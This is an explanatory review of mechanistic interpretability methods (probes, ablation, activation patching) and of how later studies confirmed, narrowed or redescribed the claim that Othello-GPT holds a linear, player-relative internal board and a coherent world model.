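# Reanalysis of Circuit and World-Model Claims in Language Models

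## What circuit and world-model claims say, and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets so that the model predicts text well. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but they do not write the method the trained model uses to produce an answer. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct that method from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing the answer.

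Since 2022, several groups have published detailed accounts of how language models work internally. One group reported that a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello keeps an internal record of the board. Another reported that 26 components of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, determine who receives the gift in a sentence about giving. Later researchers tested these accounts in different ways, confirming some parts and trimming or replacing others.

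### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one by computing a weight for each position and taking a weighted sum of the information there. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

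Neither type of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of one layer in a form that simplifies to

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and MLP. Following the equation through all the layers, the final residual stream equals the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP in the model. Experiments on single parts rely on this, since a researcher can take one term out of the sum and put another in its place. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before a component receives it. For a fixed input, the survey treats that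 step as little more than a change of scale.

The model converts its final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. An exponential function then turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. Circuit studies often measure success by the logit difference between the right answer and a particular wrong one. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends this measure because a component that raises both logits equally does not change the difference.

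### Claims that a model represents something

One type of claim is that a piece of information is present at a certain place in the model. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier they train on the model's activations while keeping the model fixed. To look for the tense of a sentence, for example, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activation vector at one layer for each, trains the probe on some of these vectors to predict "past" or "present", and measures its accuracy on the rest.

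A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector. A more flexible probe can compute the property from other information in the activations, in which case its success is weak evidence that the model represents the property. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

World-model claims are an ambitious version of this. Here the information is the state of whatever produced the text or the moves, such as the position on a game board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed an exact definition. Let w be the true state of the world, α(w) the input that the network receives, and f₁ the part of the network that turns this input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions,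 g on the activations and φ on the world, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In words, a simple reading of the activations gives the same result as a simple description of the world. For Othello, φ could list the contents of each square, and g would be the probe.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) directly from the input. Otherwise a network would get credit for structure already in its data. Word co-occurrence counts, for instance, already contain a rough linear model of the relation between countries and their capitals. A separate condition, "causal", requires that the representation help produce the output.

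This definition concerns how a system works internally, not how well it performs. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Other researchers judge world models by behaviour, so two groups can study the same network, accept each other's data and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

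### Why a successful probe does not prove use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built a case in which a probe found information that could not have helped the model. They trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a vector, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of the 392,702 sentence pairs in the training data, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

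A probe nevertheless predicted tense from the resulting vectors with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 80 to 83 per cent, for encoders trained on an equally large sample of the ordinary collection. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors used to initialise the encoders. In a separate experiment on unrestricted data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered probe accuracy from 75–84 per cent to 60–63 per cent.

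These encoders were simpler than transformers, so the exact figures may not apply to transformers. In either kind of model, though, a probe measures whether someone outside the model can extract information from an activation, and it's possible that no later component uses that information.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reaches a similar position from theories of representation. On the mainstream view it describes, an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Standard probes provide evidence only that the pattern carries the information.

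To find out about influence, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a linear probe has found and removes from the activation h its component along that direction:

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

One test removes a direction from a model's activation and lets the model continue from the altered activation. If its answers get worse, something along that direction probably mattered, although an imperfect removal may also have damaged other information. If its answers do not get worse, the result is ambiguous because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. A more informative experiment inserts the opposite value and checks whether the output changes to match. For a game-playing model, researchers edit the represented board and check whether the predicted moves fit the edited position.

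### Claims that components compute something

A circuit claim is a claim about which components of a model carry out a task. Researchers represent the model as a graph in which each node is a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and each edge connects a component to a later one. Each component has an edge to every component in later layers, because its output forms part of the residual stream they receive. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is claimed to carry out the task.

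The basic test is ablation, which means replacing an activation in order to remove its information. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". Suppose a researcher wants to know what L9H6 (layer 9, head 6) contributes. The researcher runs the model on the sentence, swaps the head's output for something else, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If the difference falls from 3 to 1, to use invented figures, the head's measured effect is 2. There are three common choices for the replacement:

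- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, for example the same sentence with many different names.
- Resample ablation inserts the head's output on one other prompt, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in this version, so nothing marks out one of the names as the answer.

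The choice of ablation method determines what the experiment removes. Zero ablation removes everything the head was adding, including any contribution unrelated to names. Zero is also an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training, so performance may fall only because the input is unfamiliar.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal range. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that both methods remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve what is constant. On the Mary sentence, the ablated head would keep any contribution it makes to general grammar. A circuit found this way may explain how the model chooses between two names but leave out the components that make it predict a name at all.

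Replacing a component's output with its average can insert a value that the component never normally produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie around the edge of a circle, so that their average lies at the centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting an output that the component actually produced.

Researchers also choose between ablating nodes and ablating edges. If they replace the output of head L7H3 as a node, every later component receives the changed residual stream. If they replace only the edge from L7H3 to L9H6, L9H6 receives the changed output while all other components still receive L7H3's original output. On the Mary sentence, ablating the node could show that L7H3 matters to the answer, and ablating the edge tests whether it matters through its direct connection to L9H6. To test a whole circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside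 it and check how much of the model's performance on the task remains.

### Activation patching and its two directions

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, in which a researcher inserts an activation recorded on one prompt into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for each component of interest.

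The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate activations that track the prompt's language and could miss those related to the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that the results hold only for the kind of prompts tested. Many disputes about circuits start when people mistake a result from one sentence template for a result about a general ability.

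The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". Inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary to maintain it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary component C, which depends on two others, A and B, to show how much the results of restoring and corrupting components can differ. If C needs both A and B, restoring only one does not bring the behaviour back, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect, because the other still works.

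A null result therefore needs careful interpretation. The example of A and B suggests that a patched component may hold the relevant information and still be unable to change the output without its partner. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-expert audiences, therefore seems to draw too strong a conclusion when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was encoded elsewhere. Redundancy can also make an important head look dispensable, because another head compensates when a researcher removes the first.

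### What a reanalysis can establish

A reanalysis confirms a claim when a new test that could have contradicted it gives the predicted result. It redescribes the claim when the original observations hold up but a different description fits them better. For example, a linear probe could read the Othello board once researchers labelled the pieces from the current player's side. A reanalysis narrows a claim when the claim holds for fewer prompts, models or measures than the original paper suggested. It replaces the claim when the evidence favours a different mechanism for the same behaviour.

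Replacing a claim requires the most evidence. A circuit that fails under a new ablation has lost some support, but the failure does not show what the model does instead, and the new ablation may have changed the task the circuit was tested on. Most papers also make several claims, so a retest can confirm that certain heads matter but replace the explanation of what they do.

How much a confirmation should count depends partly on who obtained it and how. Some reanalyses share an author with the paper they test. Martin Wattenberg, for example, co-wrote both the original Othello study and an early reanalysis of it. A shared author knows the data and the code, but may also carry over the assumptions behind the first result. Groups that share no authors with the original paper can still be more or less independent of it. Barez and colleagues note that many techniques in the field involve substantial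 choices of settings, that results vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and that papers often under-report reproducibility. A new group that reuses the original prompts, code and ablation inherits those choices, so its agreement should probably count for less than agreement from a test built in another way.

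## Othello-GPT probed again: the board is linear when read from the player's side

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Four discs start in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so working out who holds each square from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

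Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to test whether a model trained only on sequences memorises surface regularities or learns something about the process that produced the sequences. Their model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board, the rules or the disc colours. The trained model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

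Memorisation cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the model. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had not seen.

### The original evidence for a nonlinear board

To look for the board inside the model, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent at every layer. On an untrained copy of the network, their error rates were about 27 per cent, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could recover. Two-layer probes had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer. Their error rate on the untrained network stayed above 25 per cent, which suggests that they were not simply computing the board from any record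 of the moves.

They then tested whether the model uses this information. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe reported the new state:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's output is from the desired board, and α sets the size of the step. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise continue to use the unedited board.

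If the edited board has N legal moves, a model that uses that board should rank those N moves highest. Li and colleagues counted as errors every legal move missing from the top N and every illegal move in it. Over 1,000 positions, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions scored against the same edited boards. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in 17 positions.

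A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The model had never seen a game leading to such a board, yet the average error was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the strongest part of the original evidence, since a memorised link between move sequences and replies could hardly produce it. Li and colleagues concluded that the model has an internal representation of the board and uses it, and that this representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

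### Mine and yours in place of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained weights with different labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move. They trained linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means a disc of the player to move. Accuracy at the best layer rose from 75.0 per cent with the old black, white and empty labels to 99.6 per cent with the new ones, slightly higher than the two-layer probe's accuracy on the old labels.

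The new probes also gave a simpler way to edit the board. For each square, a linear probe supplies a direction v for each of the three states. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the mover's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the residual stream h:

h′ = h + αv

On the original study's benchmark, this edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no edit. Another experiment erased discs, which no legal move in Othello does. Adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

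Nanda and colleagues made the edit by adding the vector at every layer. When they edited too few layers, the model kept predicting moves for the old board. They suggest that information from earlier layers persists in the residual stream, or that later components undo the edit.

Other parts of the model also fit the relative description. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's moves. A linear probe could identify the discs that had just changed colour. Subtracting the probe's "flipped" direction from the activations moved the predictions towards a board on which the disc had not flipped, and reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit was weaker than the direct one, but it suggests that the model uses the flips as well as the final state of each square.

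### Why the first linear probe failed

A short calculation explains the failure with black and white. Let s be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = s × p

Logicians call this relation an exclusive-or: the disc is white when exactly one of s and p is −1. Suppose that the activations hold s and p along separate directions, and that a linear probe tries to recover the colour with a weighted sum a·s + b·p + d, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two ways for a disc to be black require

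a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0

Adding these gives d > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0

Adding these gives d < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. A weighted sum could still get three of the four cases right, but ordinary probe training does not reach that solution when the cases are equally common. Training minimises the average penalty for confident mistakes, which in this case is smallest when a, b and d are all zero and each colour gets a probability of one half.

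If Othello-GPT also stored the product s × p along a separate direction, a linear probe could read colour directly and the argument would not apply. The linear probe's failure is therefore evidence that the model does not store the product this way. A two-layer probe can compute the product, so much of its success on black and white probably came from combining the relative board with the player to move.

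The size of the failure also fits. After t moves, 60 − t squares are empty. The model reads between 1 and 59 moves, so on average 30 of the 64 squares, or 47 per cent, are empty. (The original paper gives both 53 and 47 per cent as the error rate of a probe that always answers "empty". The count of moves supports 53.) A probe that recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for the colour of the rest would score

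46.9 + 53.1 / 2 ≈ 73.4 per cent

It is reasonable to assume perfect recognition of empty squares, since a square is empty exactly when no move in the list names it. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe already separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

The observed 75 per cent is a little higher than 73.4. A probe can do slightly better than a coin toss because discs on some squares are more often one colour than the other, and reaching 75 requires the right colour on only about 53 per cent of occupied squares. The 2022 paper's figures are harder to explain. Its best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4 per cent, which would require the right colour on about 62 per cent of occupied squares. The exclusive-or explains why linear probes did so much worse than two-layer ones, but it does not by itself predict the 20.4 per cent error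 rate.

### What the relabelling revised

The original study claimed that the model's activations encode the board, that the model uses this encoding, and that the encoding is nonlinear. Only the third claim needed revision. Nanda and colleagues write that their results "do not contradict" the earlier ones, and they are right about the first two claims, since the new probes recover the board more accurately and the new edits work about as well.

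The exclusive-or may also explain why the old edits worked even though their probe used less natural labels. In any one position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black also changes whose disc it is. Gradient steps that lowered the probe's error could therefore have moved the activation along the mine/yours direction for that square, which is roughly what the later method does directly.

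"Do not contradict" is somewhat generous when it comes to form. Absolute colour is still a nonlinear function of these activations, but the nonlinearity comes from the labels, so it no longer seems right to call the model's board inherently nonlinear. Under the earlier definition of a world model, both descriptions of the board are simple, but only the relative one allows the reading g to be linear.

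Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, but his role in the second makes this less of a concern. That paper's statement of contributions credits Nanda with discovering the relative encoding and Lee with running all the experiments, while Wattenberg helped with editing and supplied an analogy. The paper also revises his earlier conclusion. The reuse of the same weights and benchmark is a bigger concern, because it leaves open whether another training run would produce the same encoding.

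### The linear representation hypothesis

The result attracted interest because of the linear representation hypothesis, the broader idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so that one can read each feature with a weighted sum and change it by adding a vector. Nanda and colleagues trace the hypothesis to 2013 work on word vectors and, writing in 2023, describe it as controversial and without conclusive empirical support.

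Much of reverse-engineering models depends on features being linear. Because the residual stream is a sum, any linear function of it splits into one contribution from each component. If "this square is mine" is a direction, a researcher can measure how much each head and each MLP pushed the activation along it. A nonlinear feature does not split this way, so a model whose important features were all nonlinear would be much harder to reverse-engineer.

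Othello-GPT had looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because the model used information that only a nonlinear probe seemed able to read. The hypothesis gave reason to expect that the probe was computing the board from a different set of features that were linear, and researchers later found such features. This is a success for the hypothesis, but it comes from one small model of one game and cannot establish how large language models represent most of what they know.

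The hypothesis could also become impossible to refute, because its defenders can propose new labels whenever a linear probe fails. In Wattenberg's analogy, a neuron in a model of physics holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and since gravitational force depends on squared distance, neither description is obviously the right one.

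In Othello, evidence beyond the probe's success supports labelling discs as the mover's or the opponent's. The rules for legal moves depend on this distinction, some attention heads separate the two players' moves, and edits along the proposed directions change the predictions as expected. Without this support, relabelling until a probe succeeds would be weak evidence.

### Checks on newly trained models

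*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) shares no authors with either earlier paper and uses separately trained models. Linear probes on its 8-layer model reached about 76 per cent accuracy when the labels were black and white, and 99.5 per cent when they were mine and yours, nearly the same as the earlier results. The relative encoding is therefore not specific to one set of weights.

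Hazineh and colleagues also trained much smaller models. One with a single layer and a single head still chose legal moves about 95 per cent of the time, and linear probes on one-layer models recovered most of the board. To test whether the models used this board representation, they took two different moves from the same position, edited the activations after one move to match the board after the other, and compared the two sets of predictions. The edit had no effect in one-layer models, but with four layers and one head it worked much as it did in the 8-layer model.

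This looks like another case where a probe finds information that the model doesn't use. But the test may be weaker evidence than it seems, because after the only layer has finished, no attention head or MLP remains to act on an edited board, only the final conversion to scores. The same problem may partly explain why edits to the last two layers of the 8-layer model had no effect, even though probes there were almost perfect.

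In the 8-layer model, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on surface statistics late in the game, where Nanda and colleagues had found that it often predicts legal moves before it finishes computing the board. But when Nanda and colleagues restricted their edits to the second half of the game, only 0.11 errors remained, against 1.99 without an edit. The two results are compatible because Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, while Hazineh and colleagues edited one at a time. The board still influences late moves, perhaps alongside other information.

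Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, which shows that legal play does not depend on one architecture. Training a model on ordinary language first sometimes made it worse at the game.

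Yuan and Søgaard's evidence about representations is harder to interpret. They took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games, learned a linear mapping from one set to the other, and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the second set in direction. The scores ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent, which Yuan and Søgaard regard as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

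That conclusion seems too strong. The measure compares models only with each other, not with a board. Two models could score highly because both record the latest move, the number of moves played or the likely replies, even if neither represents which discs have flipped. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and between 24 and 38 per cent of their top moves on synthetic games were illegal, so their agreement cannot show that they share an accurate representation of the board.

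Yuan and Søgaard also give examples in which the square closest to the predicted move in the model's embeddings is next to it on the board. These examples support the claim that the models learn the layout of the squares, but they do not show whether the models track the discs or whether they do so linearly.

### How much of the board the moves give away

A probe can score well on Othello without any flips having been computed, because the moves themselves reveal which squares are occupied and who first took them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much this matters. His method compares a probe's score with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a simple summary of the input, and a ceiling, the best accuracy that the full input permits. The normalised score is

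U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple summary, and 1 means it recovers everything the summary leaves out. The moves determine the board completely, so the highest possible score for Othello is 1.

Garg built the baseline in three stages. Using only the square and the number of moves played gave an accuracy of 0.62. Adding details about the last few moves raised it to 0.66. Adding who placed a disc on each square, and how long ago, raised it to 0.80. The last addition describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, so any accuracy above 0.80 reflects the effect of flips.

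On new random games run through the original weights, the linear probe for black and white scored 0.745. This is below the floor, which is the score of a classifier that remembers who placed each disc and ignores every flip. The linear probe for mine and yours scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.81, closing 92 per cent of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. The two floors are almost the same, so the relative probe does not succeed only because mine and yours are easier to guess from the moves.

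The table gives the best accuracy at any layer, in per cent, from each group that probed for the board.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Hazineh and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 74.5 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3 | 98.7 | – | 89.2 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 99.6 | 99.5 | 98.6 |

Garg's figure for the nonlinear probe is probably lower because he trained it on less data. He used about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies, and treats his probe accuracies as lower bounds. With so little data, the nonlinear probe lost far more accuracy than the linear probe for mine and yours. This would be expected if the nonlinear probe had to learn the exclusive-or from examples, while the linear probe could read the relative board with a weighted sum.

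The floor depends on what goes into the summary. A summary that approximated flips with rules of thumb would predict more of the board and leave less for the probe to add. This matters because, on one account, Othello-GPT itself relies on many such heuristics. Garg's method also measures only what a probe can read, so the evidence that the model uses the board still comes from the edits.

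## How Othello-GPT computes the board, and whether its world is coherent

Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing that representation changes the model's next move. These experiments don't show how the model computes the board from a list of moves, or whether it responds the same way to different games that reach the same position.

Researchers disagree about this partly because some use "world model" in a weaker sense than others. In the weak sense, a world model is any information in the activations about the process behind the data. Hazineh and colleagues use the term this way, as do Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) in *MetaOthello*, who require only that the representation be sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state. Stronger senses also require that the model use the representation and behave coherently, meaning that its behaviour fits one set of states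 and rules whatever history led to the current state.

Li and colleagues set out to test whether Othello-GPT relies on surface statistics or an internal board. A model could also fall between the two by computing a real board with unreliable shortcuts, and several later studies suggest that Othello-GPT does something like this.

### Legal moves before the board

If the model computed the board first and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which each was complete. They counted the board as complete when their linear probe classified all 64 squares correctly. For the moves, they applied the model's final conversion to scores at each layer, and counted the moves as complete when the N highest-scoring moves were the N legal ones.

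From about move 30, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probe did not find a fully correct board at any layer.

This could be partly because getting all 64 squares right is a demanding standard. A probe that is right on 99 per cent of squares would get the whole board right only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90 per cent of the squares, or only a minimum set of squares that makes each legal move playable. The moves still came first in many late positions.

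They suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. For example, the model might combine "empty" with "surrounded by my discs". Because edits to the board still changed late predictions, the model may contain several circuits for finding legal moves, or it may make a rough guess in early layers and refine it with the board later.

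### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after each move, the way a person following a game does. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about as many layers as the longest game has moves, and the model has only eight. An attention head can read from earlier positions in the game, but only what the preceding layers have computed there, which is an unfinished board.

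In 2024, an interim report from a research training programme proposed that the model instead adds up many rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study behind the report, traced one of these rules to a single neuron, one of the units that make up an MLP. This was neuron 421 in layer 1, counting both from zero. Its rule is:

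If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The four squares lie in a line, so a player who takes A4 often traps discs along it. The flipped discs are "yours" from the next player's perspective. The rule can fail because the new disc may trap discs in another direction.

The case study also traced what activates neuron 421. One neuron in layer 0 activates it when a player takes A4. Another suppresses it if neither player had taken B4 before A4. Three attention heads supply the information about B4 from its earlier position in the move list. This matches the companion note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, in which heads in the first layer pass on which squares the players have already taken. The case study did not look for the corresponding mechanism for C4.

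The test used 50 games. In 13 of them, B4 or C4 did not end up as "yours" after a player took A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was blank, and the neuron stayed inactive, as the rule predicts. In the other seven, B4 or C4 belonged to the player to move, but the neuron still fired and pushed the square the wrong way. The probe's reading of these squares was wrong or undecided in the early layers and correct by layer 4, as one would expect if later rules correct earlier ones.

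Even where the rule applies, it only partly explains the change in the probe's reading. In the position that prompted the study, neuron 421 contributed about 37 per cent of the change in the probe's reading of C4 between two layers. About 60 per cent of the neuron's activation came from the signal about A4, so the rule accounts for roughly 22 per cent of the change.

The interim report also examined how the model computes legal moves from the board. The researchers counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that promote a single move identified about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. When the researchers ablated pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the matching move fell by an average of 1.5 per cent, while the probabilities of other squares barely changed. In the final layer, ablation raised the probability of the matching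 move by 15 per cent, so those neurons seem to suppress legal moves. The researchers suspect that this evens out the probabilities, since moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones.

The small effect of 1.5 per cent fits a model with many overlapping rules, but it also means that no single neuron explains much. The researchers called the "bag of independent heuristics" their best guess and said they could not rule out that the model also learns a single succinct algorithm. The case study likewise left the general claim for future work. It shows that at least one such rule exists and how it operates, but not that rules like it together account for the whole board.

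### Copying each square's previous colour

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later project that began as a bachelor's thesis, gives attention heads a larger role. On this account, heads copy each square's previous colour from earlier points in the game. If so, the rest of the network would mainly have to compute which discs have changed.

Copying a disc's label from an earlier move is complicated because "mine" and "yours" swap after each move. A disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now, unless the move flipped it. A head that attends two moves back can copy the label unchanged, while a head that attends one move back has to reverse it. The heads that attend only to one player's moves would be well suited to this copying, although that is inferred from their behavior.

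The project also defined rules for flips. A rule holds when a given number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a particular "yours" disc. The project compared neurons' activations when a rule held and when it did not, and it reports mild evidence against the view that single neurons are interpretable.

This narrows the interim report's account but doesn't refute it. A group of neurons could carry out a local rule together even if none of them does so alone, and neuron 421 may then be an unusually tidy example. The model could also combine copying with local rules, with attention heads carrying old colours forward and MLPs applying the flips.

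### Two histories that reach the same position

Behavioural tests avoid these questions about components. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the principle that two histories leading to the same state must allow the same continuations, and that if they lead to different states, one must allow at least one continuation that the other does not.

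A small example is a game with two columns, left (L) and right (R), each with room for two discs. A move adds a disc to one column and is legal if that column has room. The histories LR and RL lead to the same state, with one disc in each column. The histories L and R lead to different states, but both allow either column next. Only a longer continuation, such as LL, distinguishes them. LL is legal after R, but after L it would put three discs in the left column.

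Now suppose that a model has learned only a surface pattern, never to choose the same column three times in a row. It accepts both columns after L and after R, so a test of the next move finds nothing wrong. The two measures of Vafa and colleagues do find a problem:

- Compression compares histories that reach the same state. After LR, the model rejects RR because it would make three Rs in a row, but after RL it accepts RR. Since the state is the same, it scores 0 on this pair.
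- Distinction compares histories that reach different states. The shortest continuations that are legal after R but not after L are LL, LRL and RLL. The model separates the histories only by LL, so its recall is 1/3. Its precision is 1, because the one distinction it draws is correct.

In general, let T be the continuations that are legal after the first history but not the second, and M the ones that the model accepts after the first but not the second. Let B and Bₘ be the shortest continuations in T and M, meaning those that separate the histories only at their last move. Then

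recall = |B ∩ M| / |B| and precision = |Bₘ ∩ T| / |Bₘ|

Next-move accuracy can be badly misleading, because a model can score highly without any information about the board. In a larger version of the game, with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, a model that gives every column the same probability in every position suggests a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, but its recall is 0.

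Language models give every token a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. They applied the measures to both models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and one on championship games.

They also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions through a network of 4,580 intersections. They trained one model on shortest paths, a second on shortest paths with randomly altered distances ("noisy"), and a third on random walks.

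In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen move or turn with a random legal one and checked whether the whole game or route remained valid. The table gives their results with detours at 10 per cent of steps.

| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Share valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
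| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Most Othello-GPT studies have probed the model trained on random games, which passes these tests almost perfectly. The paper is therefore good evidence that this model represents the board coherently, though its overall conclusion is that models' implicit world models are less coherent than they look.

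The championship model's score of 0 on compression is harder to interpret. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model that predicts their play may give a bad but legal move a probability below 1 per cent, which the test counts as rejecting the move. The detour results are better evidence because they depend on whether the model's own moves are legal. Without detours, all the championship model's games were valid. When 1 per cent of its moves were replaced, only 66 per cent were. The model may never have learned the full rules, or may have learned them only for the positions that strong players reach.

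The taxi models did well on ordinary tests. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

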